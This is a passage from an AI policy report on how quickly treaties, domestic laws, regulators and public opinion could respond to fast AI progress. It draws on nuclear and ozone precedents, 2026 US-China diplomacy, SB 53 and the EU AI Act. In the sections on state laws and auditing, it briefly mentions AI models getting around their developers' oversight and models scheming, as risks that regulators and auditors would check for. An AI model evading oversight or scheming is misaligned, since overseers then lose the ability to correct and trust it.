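The stages can overlap, and some treaties skip the last one. The table gives dates for four well-known treaties. The Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty would prohibit underground tests too. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is meant to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. The Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

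| Treaty | From first proposal or warning to formal talks | From formal talks to signature | From signature to taking effect | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban | 1954 to October 1958 | 4 years 9 months (to August 1963) | 2 months | Each country watches the others |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1958 to August 1965, when the US offered a draft | 2 years 11 months (to July 1968) | 20 months | International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957 |
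| Montreal Protocol | 1974 to January 1982 | 5 years 8 months (to September 1987) | 15 months | Governments report their own figures |
| Comprehensive Test Ban | 1954 to January 1994 | 2 years 8 months (to September 1996) | Not in force after 30 years | Monitoring stations, most of them already working |

In all four cases, formal talks took about three to six years. The time needed for ratification varied far more, largely because negotiators chose different rules for when each treaty would take effect. The Comprehensive Test Ban can't take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, so each has a veto. Several, including the United States, China and India, never have. The Montreal Protocol needed only 11 countries, provided they accounted for two-thirds of the world's use of the chemicals. The Partial Test Ban needed three. An AI agreement could take effect as soon as the United States and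 China ratified it, with other countries joining later.

### Why the 1963 test ban was fast

In 1958, American, British and Soviet diplomats began talks on ending nuclear tests. The talks stalled over underground explosions, which are hard to tell apart from small earthquakes. The Americans and British wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but the Soviet government thought the inspectors would be spies. By early 1963 the Soviets were offering two or three inspections a year and the Americans were asking for seven.

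On June 10, 1963, President Kennedy announced that the three countries would hold high-level talks in Moscow. The talks opened on July 15, and ten days later the negotiators initialed a treaty. The three governments signed it on August 5, the US Senate approved it in September, and it took effect on October 10, four months after Kennedy's speech.

They managed this mainly by leaving underground tests out of the treaty, because they couldn't agree on how to verify a ban on them. Each country could detect explosions in the air, in space or under water from outside the other's borders, so the treaty banned those, and nobody had to design an inspection system or create a body to run it.

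The diplomats had also done much of the work already. They knew from five years of talks what the other side would refuse, and the Americans and British had put forward a draft of a partial test ban in August 1962. Only three governments bargained over the final text. France and China refused to sign it, but they couldn't stop it from taking effect.

By then, both leaders also wanted a deal. The Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to nuclear war in October 1962, and many voters were worried about radioactive fallout. The draft was already two months old when the crisis began, but the willingness to accept something like it had been missing.

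Negotiators agreed on the treaty quickly partly because it did so little to slow the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground and carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

The Montreal Protocol also took less time to negotiate than its total suggests. In March 1985, governments signed a framework agreement, the Vienna Convention, that committed them to little beyond research and further talks. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Talks on the protocol began in December 1986 and took nine months. Its first limits were fairly weak, but members could vote to tighten them without ratifying a new treaty, and they did so in 1990.

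If formal talks on an AI treaty had begun in December 2026 and moved at the pace of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the treaty would take effect in mid-2031. At the pace of the talks on the Montreal Protocol itself, it would take effect in January 2029, and at the pace of the Moscow talks, in early March 2027. Only the Moscow pace would give it a good chance of taking effect before a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) that arrived in 2027. But the Moscow talks followed five years of detailed bargaining, and AI diplomats have had almost none.

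### What an AI agreement would have to verify

Some promises need little checking. Two governments can agree to warn each other about accidents without sending inspectors anywhere, though either could keep quiet when an accident happened. Limits on building powerful AI need much more. The 2025 proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would restrict how much computing power anyone could use to train a model, and would also ban research that leads toward superintelligence. Countries would then have to convince each other of at least four things:

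| What inspectors would check | Main methods | How ready they are |
|---|---|---|
| Declared data centers contain the declared chips | Visits, counts and cameras | Could start once governments consent |
| Nobody is using those chips for forbidden training | Monitoring devices attached to chips, or security features built into them | Attached devices need perhaps two years of work, and new chips need longer |
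| There are no secret data centers | Sales records, satellite images, electricity use and spying | Good for very large sites, worse for small ones or smuggled chips |
| Nobody is doing forbidden research | Interviews, whistleblowers and outside experts inside companies | Weak, with little practice so far |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work. One relies on features built into chips, two on separate devices and three on people. Using several at once would make cheating much harder, but engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies.

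Forbidden research is hard to detect from outside, as underground nuclear tests were. Research of this kind has also shortened the forecasts. METR found that Anthropic's faster progress didn't come from faster growth in training compute, so a quick deal that covered only giant training runs might miss the main cause of the speedup. A deal on compute could still help if it also limited the chips researchers use for experiments.

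Limits on computing power also weaken over time, because better algorithms need less of it to get the same results. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the amount needed halved every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If that rate continues, a limit chosen at the start of a six-year negotiation would be about 500 times too loose by the end. If AI is now speeding up the search for better algorithms, the limit would weaken even faster. An AI treaty would therefore need something like the Montreal Protocol's rule for tightening limits by a vote.

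Outside experts working inside AI companies might catch some of what chip monitoring misses. The closest precedent is METR's assessment of Anthropic, but rival governments would probably want to see the kind of information that Anthropic redacted.

Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, thinks this makes an enforceable agreement politically impossible for now. It argues that China can't accept outsiders having access to secret model weights and training processes, while the United States sees no reason to limit its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home. Even if a monitoring device revealed only whether a country was following the rules, its developers would first have to convince officials on both sides that it wasn't being used to spy on them and that the other side couldn't fool it.

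### Diplomacy in late 2026

The United States and China are still mostly at the first stage. On September 26, after a three-day summit in Washington, they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI-related incidents to each other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

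*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council calling it the "AI Dialogue." The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the American name doesn't show that the two countries are discussing limits on AI that is much better than people at everything.

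In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

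Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). On November 20, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work. The promise also doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI.

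These small steps could matter later. Governments can't agree on a capability limit unless they measure capabilities in roughly the same way, and sharing test methods is a start. On June 20, 1963, less than four weeks before the Moscow talks opened, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their own crisis hotline.

Britain is trying to bring in more countries. In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to broker an AI agreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). Ten weeks later, he proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should check their work; and AI should serve good purposes and stay out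 of the hands of bad actors (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

Shortening timelines seem to have influenced Burnham's announcement. According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the prime minister told a parliamentary committee that the prospect of AI building better AI without people had "come a lot closer in recent months." He also read from a letter in which Britain's AI Security Institute warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Britain is now pursuing this agreement ahead of a domestic AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

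The guardrails don't yet limit anyone's training or research, and they include no numbers that an inspector could check. The AI Security Institute has promised details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. Burnham also suggested the independent experts might work inside AI companies. Byrne, a member of the committee, asked whether companies would accept these principles, given how much of METR's evidence Anthropic had redacted.

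Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, internal disagreements and very tight timetables among the compact's obstacles. G20 leaders usually hold their main summit late in the year, and a compact adopted at the end of 2027 could come after the first SAR. G20 declarations aren't legally binding, so the compact would avoid the long wait for ratification, but a country could also ignore it.

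### Whether governments can agree before a crisis

Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, argues that agreements designed before governments have a strong reason to want them will nearly always fail. The essay predates the diplomacy of 2026, and its argument has three main parts:

- **Incentives.** The United States gains little from a treaty, and verification would force both great powers to expose valuable secrets. Smaller countries have too little leverage to change this.
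- **Beliefs.** Governments disagree about how important AI will be, so they also disagree about how much to give up for an agreement.
- **Timing.** Each time a government realizes that AI matters more than it thought, its priorities change and it reopens old compromises. The European Union's AI Act began as a technical law about consumer markets, but it almost failed once AI became politically important and national leaders got involved.

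Leicht therefore expects narrow agreements that respond to particular events. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty is one example. The winners of the First World War kept up an expensive naval arms race for years afterward and stopped only when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. Chatham House also thinks lasting rules may come only after a crisis, but it cites Leicht's work on a related question, so its agreement isn't fully independent evidence.

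A timeline shock makes the timing problem worse because governments may change their minds several times in one year. A treaty that diplomats began in response to deepfakes or job losses could be about superintelligence by the time they finished it. But a shock could also provide the missing incentive. Burnham changed position without a catastrophe, although growing numbers of AI-assisted cyberattacks probably helped.

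The historical cases support a weaker version of Leicht's argument. Governments accepted the limits in the Partial Test Ban after the Cuban missile crisis, and the limits in the Montreal Protocol after scientists found the ozone hole. But they signed the Vienna Convention before that discovery, and it gave them a place to negotiate afterwards. They also founded the International Atomic Energy Agency 11 years before they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. So early agreements about institutions and procedures can be useful even when it is too soon to agree on limits.

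Waiting for a crisis is especially dangerous with AI. The crisis has to be serious enough to change governments' minds, mild enough to recover from, and early enough for them to act. If a takeoff lasts only a few months, the event that persuades governments might come after the point of no return.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of MIRI acknowledge that governments don't currently agree on the need to halt frontier AI development, and propose preparing for a time when the political will exists. They want the world to build an "Off Switch," meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt this development on demand. They think people who disagree about the need for a halt should still want the ability to stop, and that the monitoring involved would also help against terrorism and conflict between countries.

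Leicht also wants to prepare, by keeping short draft texts "in the drawer" that leaders could adopt at a 2 a.m. crisis meeting. Each draft would cover one problem, and leaders could take the useful parts without the rest. The two proposals differ mainly in how much governments would have to do before a crisis. Outside experts can write drafts and build prototypes, but only governments can put monitors in data centers or create legal powers to shut the centers down. If Leicht is right about incentives, governments won't do much of that in advance.

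Governments could also prepare the wrong kind of agreement. Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don’t Need an AI Grand Bargain*, thinks a comprehensive deal may be too ambitious, but warns that if the two countries focus only on what they can agree on today, their rules could soon become obsolete. Preparing several short drafts with adjustable limits would reduce both risks.

Events so far partly fit Leicht's prediction. The United States and China have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but neither has accepted a limit on its own AI development.

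### What people can prepare in advance

People can do some of the work for nearly every stage of a treaty before governments are ready to agree, but every stage except verification research ends with a decision that only governments can make.

| Stage | Possible in advance | Has to wait for governments |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing there is a problem | Shared tests, evidence and briefings | Leaders believing the evidence |
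| Bargaining | Draft texts and lists of possible trades | The concessions themselves |
| Verification | Building devices and paying experts to attack them | Permission to install them in a rival's data centers |
| Signature and ratification | Choosing rules that need only a few countries | Votes and signatures |
| Inspecting body | Training inspectors and finding an organization to host them | Legal power to enter sites |

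Preparation could save a lot of time. Suppose a crisis persuades the United States and China to limit AI training, and they reach a binding agreement in four months, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did. Engineers then need six months to install monitoring devices. If the devices already exist, the agreement starts working after 10 months. If engineers start developing them only after the agreement, and that takes two years, it starts working after 34 months. The six months is a guess, and the two years comes from Scher and Thiergart's estimate for the monitoring processor. Temporary measures, such as counting chips and completely shutting down some data centers, could provide some protection in the meantime.

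An American president can save time by making a deal that isn't a treaty under American law and so doesn't need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, but such deals are less stable. The 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear program worked this way. Leicht considers it one of the best models for an AI agreement because it was narrow and had broad support, but Trump withdrew from it in 2018.

Even excellent preparation can't guarantee an agreement. In 1976, an international group of scientists began working on how to detect nuclear tests. Countries signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty twenty years later, and it still isn't in force. But the monitoring network that grew out of the scientists' work detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. Chip counts and shared model tests could also be useful before any AI treaty took effect, if the United States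 and China allowed them.

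## Laws, regulators and evaluators with less time

A government can regulate companies on its own territory without a rival's consent, so domestic rules should be quicker to make than treaties. California went from a first draft to a law in force in just under a year, but the European Union took more than five years to go from a first draft to enforcement powers over the most capable models.

### From proposal to enforcement

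| Law | First proposed | Became law | Takes effect | Time from proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2024 | Duties in August 2025, enforcement powers in August 2026 | 5 years 3 months to enforcement |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | April 2021 | August 2024 | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products | 6 years 7 months, or 7 years 3 months |
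| California, SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| New York, RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025, with a final text in March 2026 | January 2027 | 22 months |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2025 | July 2026 | January 2027 for some duties, January 2028 for audits | 23 months, or 35 months for audits |

The EU's five-year timeline slightly overstates the problem. The 2021 draft said almost nothing about general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Lawmakers added most of the rules for these models after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so that part of the law took less than four years.

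California took longer to legislate than SB 53's single year suggests, because Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the earlier bill would have required annual independent audits and incident reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to 30% of the cost of a model's computing power for repeat violations. SB 53 dropped the audits, allowed 15 days for reports and capped fines at $1 million per violation. Under the vetoed bill, audits would have begun in January 2026, two years before those in Illinois. California's lawmakers got a quick result partly by asking for less, as diplomats did when they left underground explosions out of the 1963 test ban.

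The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI, such as systems used in hiring and credit scoring, were due to start on August 2, 2026. An amendment that took effect six days earlier, on July 27, postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, says the delay was meant to give technical standards, guidelines and national authorities time to be ready first. The amendment took effect eight months after the European Commission proposed it in November 2025, although CFG had predicted that the AI Act would be difficult to amend. The EU can therefore change its law fairly quickly, at least when the change gives companies more time.

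### Which duties would apply in 2027

If a company trained a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in mid-2027, these rules would be in force:

- **European Union:** the Commission could demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them, restrict their sale and fine their developers.
- **California:** developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a safety framework and follow it. They would also have to report critical safety incidents and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally.
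- **New York:** similar duties, with only 72 hours to report an incident.
- **Illinois:** disclosures to the state and protection for whistleblowers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the duties on safety frameworks and audits start a year later.

The audits are the most important thing missing from this list. The EU's high-risk duties would be missing too, but they matter less here because they cover uses such as screening job applicants, and a SAR would be doing AI research.

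The three American laws mainly make companies tell the public and the government more, which could give an earlier warning but wouldn't stop a company from training or using a model. None of them requires a company to get permission first.

Even the warning could come late, because a company might use a SAR for its own research for months before selling it. SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer makes a model available to somebody else (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The EU's law covers developers who place AI on the European market (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*), and it is unclear whether it applies to a model that never leaves an American company's data centers.

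California covers internal use in one way. Large developers must assess the risk that a model they use internally will get around their oversight, and send the state a summary every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. If a takeoff lasted six months, officials might receive two summaries.

SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident also has gaps. It covers the theft of a model's weights only if the theft results in death or injury. A foreign government might steal a SAR and quietly use it for research without killing or injuring anyone, in which case the company wouldn't clearly have to report the theft.

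### How fast governments have moved

In 2023 Britain moved much faster than any of these legislatures. OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14. In April the British government announced a taskforce on advanced AI with £100 million in funding, and by June it had appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair. On November 1 and 2, less than eight months after GPT-4's release, Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration recognizing that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. That month Britain also turned the taskforce into a permanent body, now called the AI Security Institute.

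The United States took a similar approach that year. The White House got voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies in July and from eight more in September, according to a fact sheet copied by Longterm Wiki.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed in September 2026, after a series of safety failures at AI companies. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing," including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House announced those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each of the six companies is supposed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.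 By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have held a board committee meeting to review whether it is complying.

If the companies keep to these dates, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires them. That would be strong evidence that institutions don't always take years.

### What the speed cost

The fast responses had very little legal force. Britain's taskforce couldn't compel companies to do anything, and three years later Britain still has no dedicated AI law. Stan points out that the pledges in the 2026 accord are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline, though Trump called the accord "morally binding."

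The administration's other measures are similar. An executive order in June 2026 created a voluntary 30-day window for federal agencies to review advanced models, but Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported that the order gave the government no authority to block a release. A White House task force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, says that at its first meeting the task force commissioned a report on AI risks and didn't discuss new laws or rules.

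Staff were also scarce. Hogarth wrote that the British government department behind the taskforce employed only one frontier AI researcher when he took over. The taskforce could hire quickly because it had money and the prime minister's support, but still spent much of its first few months recruiting.

The accord leaves the companies to find auditors. METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic mostly examined one question at one company. Doing the same at all six companies at once would take about 15 full-time staff, and more to examine security or whether the companies' models were scheming. Many qualified people work for an AI company, used to work for one or have been offered a job at one, so conflicts of interest will be hard to avoid. An auditor hired on December 31 who worked as quickly as METR could publish by the end of March. An audit of a single question could therefore be ready before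 a SAR that arrived in mid-2027, even if a full audit couldn't.

The third problem was access to models. Around the time of the Bletchley summit, leading companies agreed to let governments test their models before release. By April 2024, most had not yet given the British institute that access, according to press reports. Google, Microsoft and xAI have since agreed to let the U.S. Commerce Department's AI center evaluate early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Companies can presumably leave these agreements.

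Outsiders also couldn't see how the June review would work, because the administration kept its framework secret. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' fears that the government might be quietly deciding which companies got a head start. On September 9, a coalition of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). A secret framework may be quicker to write because nobody has to consult the public, but independent experts can't check it for mistakes.

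Companies can give evaluators better access without a law requiring it. Anthropic let METR disclose that the company had redacted evidence and whether METR's conclusions depended on that evidence, so readers at least knew what kind of information was missing. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to have evaluators from several organizations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. SB 53 is weaker in one respect, because it creates no outside evaluators. It lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, but they have to describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years, so an investigator with legal powers could ask for it later.

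### Why competence takes longer than a mandate

Legislators can create a regulator with a single vote. The regulator then needs a budget, a director, technical staff, secure computers, tests that work and practice using them. Many of these steps have to happen in order. A new agency can't design good tests before it hires people who understand the models, and those people can't learn much about a company's newest model until they have access to it.

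Governments have often assigned AI oversight to agencies that specialize in other fields. California's AI incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes. New York's law creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Davis Polk, a law firm, noted that the office didn't yet have a name when Governor Kathy Hochul approved the first version of the law in December 2025. The final version gave the office the power to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

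Bank regulators know how to inspect reluctant companies, and emergency offices know how to handle urgent reports at night. This experience is useful, but it would not help them much in judging whether a developer's evidence about a scheming model was sound.

The EU had more time than any of the American states and still ran into this problem. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that many parts of the AI Act can't be enforced in practice until member countries set up their own authorities. The high-risk duties also depend on technical standards that a committee hadn't finished. Two years after getting its mandate in August 2024, the EU still lacked some of the people and documents it needed to enforce the Act.

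One response is to concentrate expertise in fewer places. The 2026 amendment expanded the enforcement role of the Commission's central AI Office, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Building one expert office is probably easier than building 27 national ones, though the AI Office still has to compete with AI companies for staff.

A timeline shock makes it harder for regulators to hire experts, because AI companies that think they are close to automating research have more reason to pay whatever it takes to keep their best people. Regulators' knowledge also goes out of date faster. Kinniment and colleagues have found that the most important AI abilities are becoming harder to measure, so even a competent agency has to keep replacing its tests. CFG recommends putting much deeper technical expertise throughout government and making policy easier to revise. Governments can start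 hiring before anybody agrees on the rules, and an expert who joined in 2026 would be useful under almost any law passed in 2027.

### Fixed dates and capability triggers

The dates in these laws didn't change when the forecasts moved sharply in November 2026. Illinois's audits will start in January 2028 whether a SAR arrives in 2027 or 2035. A rule triggered by AI capabilities would take effect earlier if those capabilities arrived earlier.

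Existing laws have triggers of a kind, although these are based on the amount of computation used in training instead of a model's abilities. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, gives the same figure for New York. The EU uses 10²⁵ to identify the general-purpose models that need the most scrutiny. Developers can estimate this number before training starts, which makes it convenient for regulators.

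The American compute threshold was out of date within about a year. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. According to a Chinese report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he also said that relying on this threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, outside regulation. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with models below the threshold but doesn't require them to.

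Anthropic is probably still covered. A commenter replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that McCandlish's statement is consistent with the company's largest models using more than 10²⁶ operations. But the law's duties for each model would then apply only to those few models.

Better algorithms will weaken this threshold further, just as they would weaken a treaty's limits on computing power. At the rate Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated, a developer at the end of 2027 will need only about 10²⁵ operations to train a model with the abilities California's legislators had in mind. Training models to reason also weakens the threshold. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that, for one of OpenAI's early reasoning models, this step took less than 10% of the computing power used for the original training, so a large gain in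 ability barely changed the total.

Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. It expects this to affect its own models more than most competitors', which makes the proposal more credible. But a lower threshold covers more ordinary models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, too many for a small agency to examine carefully. Limiting the rule to developers with high revenue, as Anthropic's proposal seems to do, would keep the number down but miss a small company with an unusually good idea.

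*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using computing power only as a first filter. Regulators would use it to find models that might be dangerous, examine those models with tests and risk assessments, and update the threshold as the technology changed. California's SB 53 provides for part of this. The state's Department of Technology has to recommend whether to change the law's definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, but only the legislature can change them. If legislators introduced a bill in January 2027 and moved as fast as they did with SB 53, the new threshold would apply in January 2028.

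Triggers based directly on capabilities avoid some of these problems, and SB 53 also has these. Each large developer must state in its framework which capabilities could make a model catastrophically dangerous, how it will test for them and what it will do if it finds them. The law then requires the developer to follow its framework, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, though fines are capped at $1 million per violation. The developer can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If Anthropic again narrowed a security standard a week before it had to meet it, the public might not find out until three weeks after the deadline.

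Regulators could set the capability thresholds themselves, but they would need a measure that is hard to argue about. OpenAI's Pachocki has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Two models with the same loss could therefore have very different abilities.

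The EU also considered a third type of trigger, the regulator's readiness. According to FoxxeLabs' summary, *Digital Omnibus Could Push EU AI Act High-Risk Compliance to December 2027*, the Commission first proposed starting the high-risk duties when the necessary standards became available. The final amendment uses fixed dates instead. That was probably wise, because tying a duty to the regulator's readiness gives opponents of the duty a reason to delay the regulator.

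In laws, as in other plans, capability triggers work better than fixed dates when timelines shorten if they measure the right thing, but they don't reduce the time needed to prepare. If the events of November 2026 had triggered Illinois's audit duty, it would have taken effect when very few people could carry it out. Fixed dates are better for building capacity, because an agency can hire and train people on a schedule, and being ready too early wastes only some money.

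A law could set both a date and a threshold. For example, audits could start on January 1, 2028, or once AI leads half of a company's research and development, whichever comes first. Anthropic already publishes its own share, which was 26% in August 2026. The company calculates this figure itself, so the law would have to let an outside evaluator check it. Regulators would also need a second measure in case companies found ways to keep the first one low. The state would have to start recruiting auditors on the day the law passed, since companies might reach the threshold within months.

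## Public opinion with less time

Legislators still have to pass any law that sets a date and a threshold for audits, and most won't impose large costs on a powerful industry unless voters want them to. Public support for some well-known causes took decades to build, which is far too long if a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) arrives in 2027. But most Americans already want slower AI development, so most of the delay may come from turning that preference into law.

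### Opinion, salience, pressure and votes

People who want a government to act may have to change four things:

- Opinion: what people answer when a pollster asks them.
- Salience: how much they care about the issue compared with others, and whether it affects how they vote.
- Organized pressure: groups that call legislators, fund candidates and hold protests.
- Votes in a legislature.

A cause can have broad public support and constant attention and still fail. In December 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. In polls over the next few months, roughly 90% of Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers, and the subject was constantly in the news. In April 2013, 54 senators voted to expand the checks, but the bill needed 60 votes. Its opponents were better organized and more likely than its supporters to choose a candidate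 on that issue alone.

### How fast opinion changed on other issues

| Issue | What pollsters asked about | Result | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | Banning it in restaurants | 17% in favor in 1987, 54% in 2005 | 2 points a year |
| Same-sex marriage | Making it legally valid | 27% in favor in 1996, 60% in 2015 | 1.7 points a year |
| Nuclear power | Building more plants | 69% in favor in July 1977, 46% in April 1979 | 13 points a year |
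| Nuclear freeze | The US and the Soviet Union both halting their nuclear buildup | About 70% or more in favor from 1982 to 1984 | Very little |

The smoking and marriage figures come from Gallup, and the nuclear power figures from CBS News and The New York Times.

Americans believed smoking was dangerous long before they supported strict rules on it. In 1954, 41% told Gallup that smoking was a cause of lung cancer, and by the late 1970s about 80% did. Ten years later, fewer than one in five wanted to ban smoking in restaurants. Support for same-sex marriage grew slowly, in part because it depended on younger people replacing older ones and on people learning that a friend or relative was gay.

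Opinion on nuclear power changed much faster because of an accident in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The polls taken before and after the accident were 21 months apart, so some of the fall in support may have come before it. Support fell to 34% after Chernobyl in 1986 but had recovered to 57% by 2008, so changes of this kind don't always last.

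An accident can also make legislators act quickly. In October 2010, Germany's parliament voted to keep the country's reactors running for longer. The Fukushima disaster began on March 11, 2011, and on June 30 the same parliament voted to close every reactor by 2022. But as with the 1963 test ban, much of the slow political work was done before the crisis. German campaigners had been organizing against nuclear power since the 1970s, the Green Party had been in parliament for most of the time since 1983, and an earlier government had passed a phase-out law in 2002.

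The nuclear freeze movement is probably the closest comparison to AI, because most people agreed with it from the start. Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, proposed the freeze in 1980. In June 1982, up to a million people rallied in New York, and that fall voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states that had it on the ballot. Public attention to the issue and organized pressure had therefore grown enormously in about two years.

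Congress was slower. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982, then passed a nonbinding one in May 1983, after the midterm elections had brought in more Democrats. The Senate rejected a freeze that October, and neither superpower adopted one. Some historians think the movement helped push President Reagan toward arms talks, but the treaty that eliminated a class of nuclear missiles came in 1987, seven years after Forsberg's proposal.

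### What Americans think about AI

In late September 2026, the polling center AP-NORC asked 2,140 American adults about the speed of AI development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% answered "too fast," 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow." About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans chose "too fast."

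Other pollsters get similar results with different wording. In February, 63% chose "too quickly" in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), although Pew also offered "not sure," which 16% chose. A May poll by YouGov (2026) put the share who thought AI was moving too fast at 71%. So months before the November forecasts, a majority already held this view.

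Many people also worry about extinction. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival." The 38% is probably a better guide than the combined 73% to how many people are seriously worried, because the words "could potentially" make it easy to express some concern. When Quinnipiac asked adults which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

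In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys to see how much the wording mattered. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives, and 55% expected more harm while 34% expected more good.

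Roser used only surveys that recruit people at random, because polls of volunteers can be badly wrong. One volunteer poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but Pew found 3% when it asked a random sample the same question. YouGov's panelists are volunteers, so its figures deserve a little less trust.

Wording matters much more when pollsters ask about stopping AI development:

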